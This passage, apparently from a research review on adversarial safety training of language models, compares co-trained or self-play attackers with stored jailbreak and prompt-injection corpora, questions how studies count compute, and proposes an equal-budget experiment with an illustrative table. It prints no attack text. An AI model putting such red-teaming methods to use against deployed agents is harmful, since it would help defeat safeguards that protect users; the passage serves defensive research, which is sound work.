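CoER's experiment with demonstrations is well controlled, but it leaves out the compute used for the earlier co-training. A developer who wanted the learned attacks would first have to run co-training or produce them some other way. With the same compute, the developer could have built a much larger set of demonstrations under fixed attacks.

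Self-RedTeam comes closest to a comparison at equal time. With ordinary demonstrations added to both methods, self-play took 3 hours 32 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B, and the fixed baseline, which trains only the defender, took 3 hours 35 minutes. Adding demonstrations to both shouldn't cancel the extra time self-play needs, so the runs probably differed in some other way. Self-play had the lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak, but the baseline appears to have trained only on plain requests, and it could have trained on stored jailbreaks in about the same time.

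*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) fixed the compute budget in advance by giving supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a method that learns from newly generated responses 30 minutes each on one GPU. The third method had the lowest ASR on both models and both benchmarks, even though a full pass through its data takes more compute. On one of the models, a full pass of supervised fine-tuning took 1.05 hours, so the time limit stopped it less than halfway through.

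The 30-minute budget includes generating responses during training but not preparing stored ones, which the paper reports separately. In a comparison of prompt injection training, leaving out the compute used to build a corpus would favour stored attacks, especially those a trained attacker produced, and could decide the result.

### The missing test at equal budgets

A fair test would train three copies of one agent, each with the same total compute budget, tasks, reward and RL algorithm. The first would train on a larger fixed corpus of attacks, the second on a corpus that an attacker rebuilds at intervals against the current version of the agent, and the third against an attacker that learns alongside it.

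The periodically refreshed corpus provides fresh attacks without continuous co-training, and the developer can use each attack several times before replacing it. The table shows how far an illustrative budget of 180,000 defender runs would go, with eight scored runs each time the defender trains on an attack.

| Source of attacks | Different attacks | Scored defender runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, with no search cost | 22,500 | 180,000 |
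| Refreshed, ten queries per attack, three uses each | About 5,300 | About 127,000 |
| Live, ten queries per attack, one use each | 10,000 | 80,000 |

With the same compute, a defender trained on live attacks gets fewer than half as many scored runs as one trained on stored attacks that take no compute to generate. Live training is therefore better only if the defender learns more than twice as much from each run, and the attacker's tokens and updates raise that threshold further. This is possible late in training, when most stored attacks always fail and give the defender no training signal under GRPO. Early in training, simple stored attacks may be the better use of compute.

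The test should compare the methods at several compute budgets and repeat each training run to show how much the results vary by chance. Each budget should include warm-up demonstrations, failed attacks and the training of any attacker used to generate the fixed dataset. An unrelated attacker should then train separately against each finished defender, using the same number of queries. The results should include attack success rate, safe task completion and clean utility.
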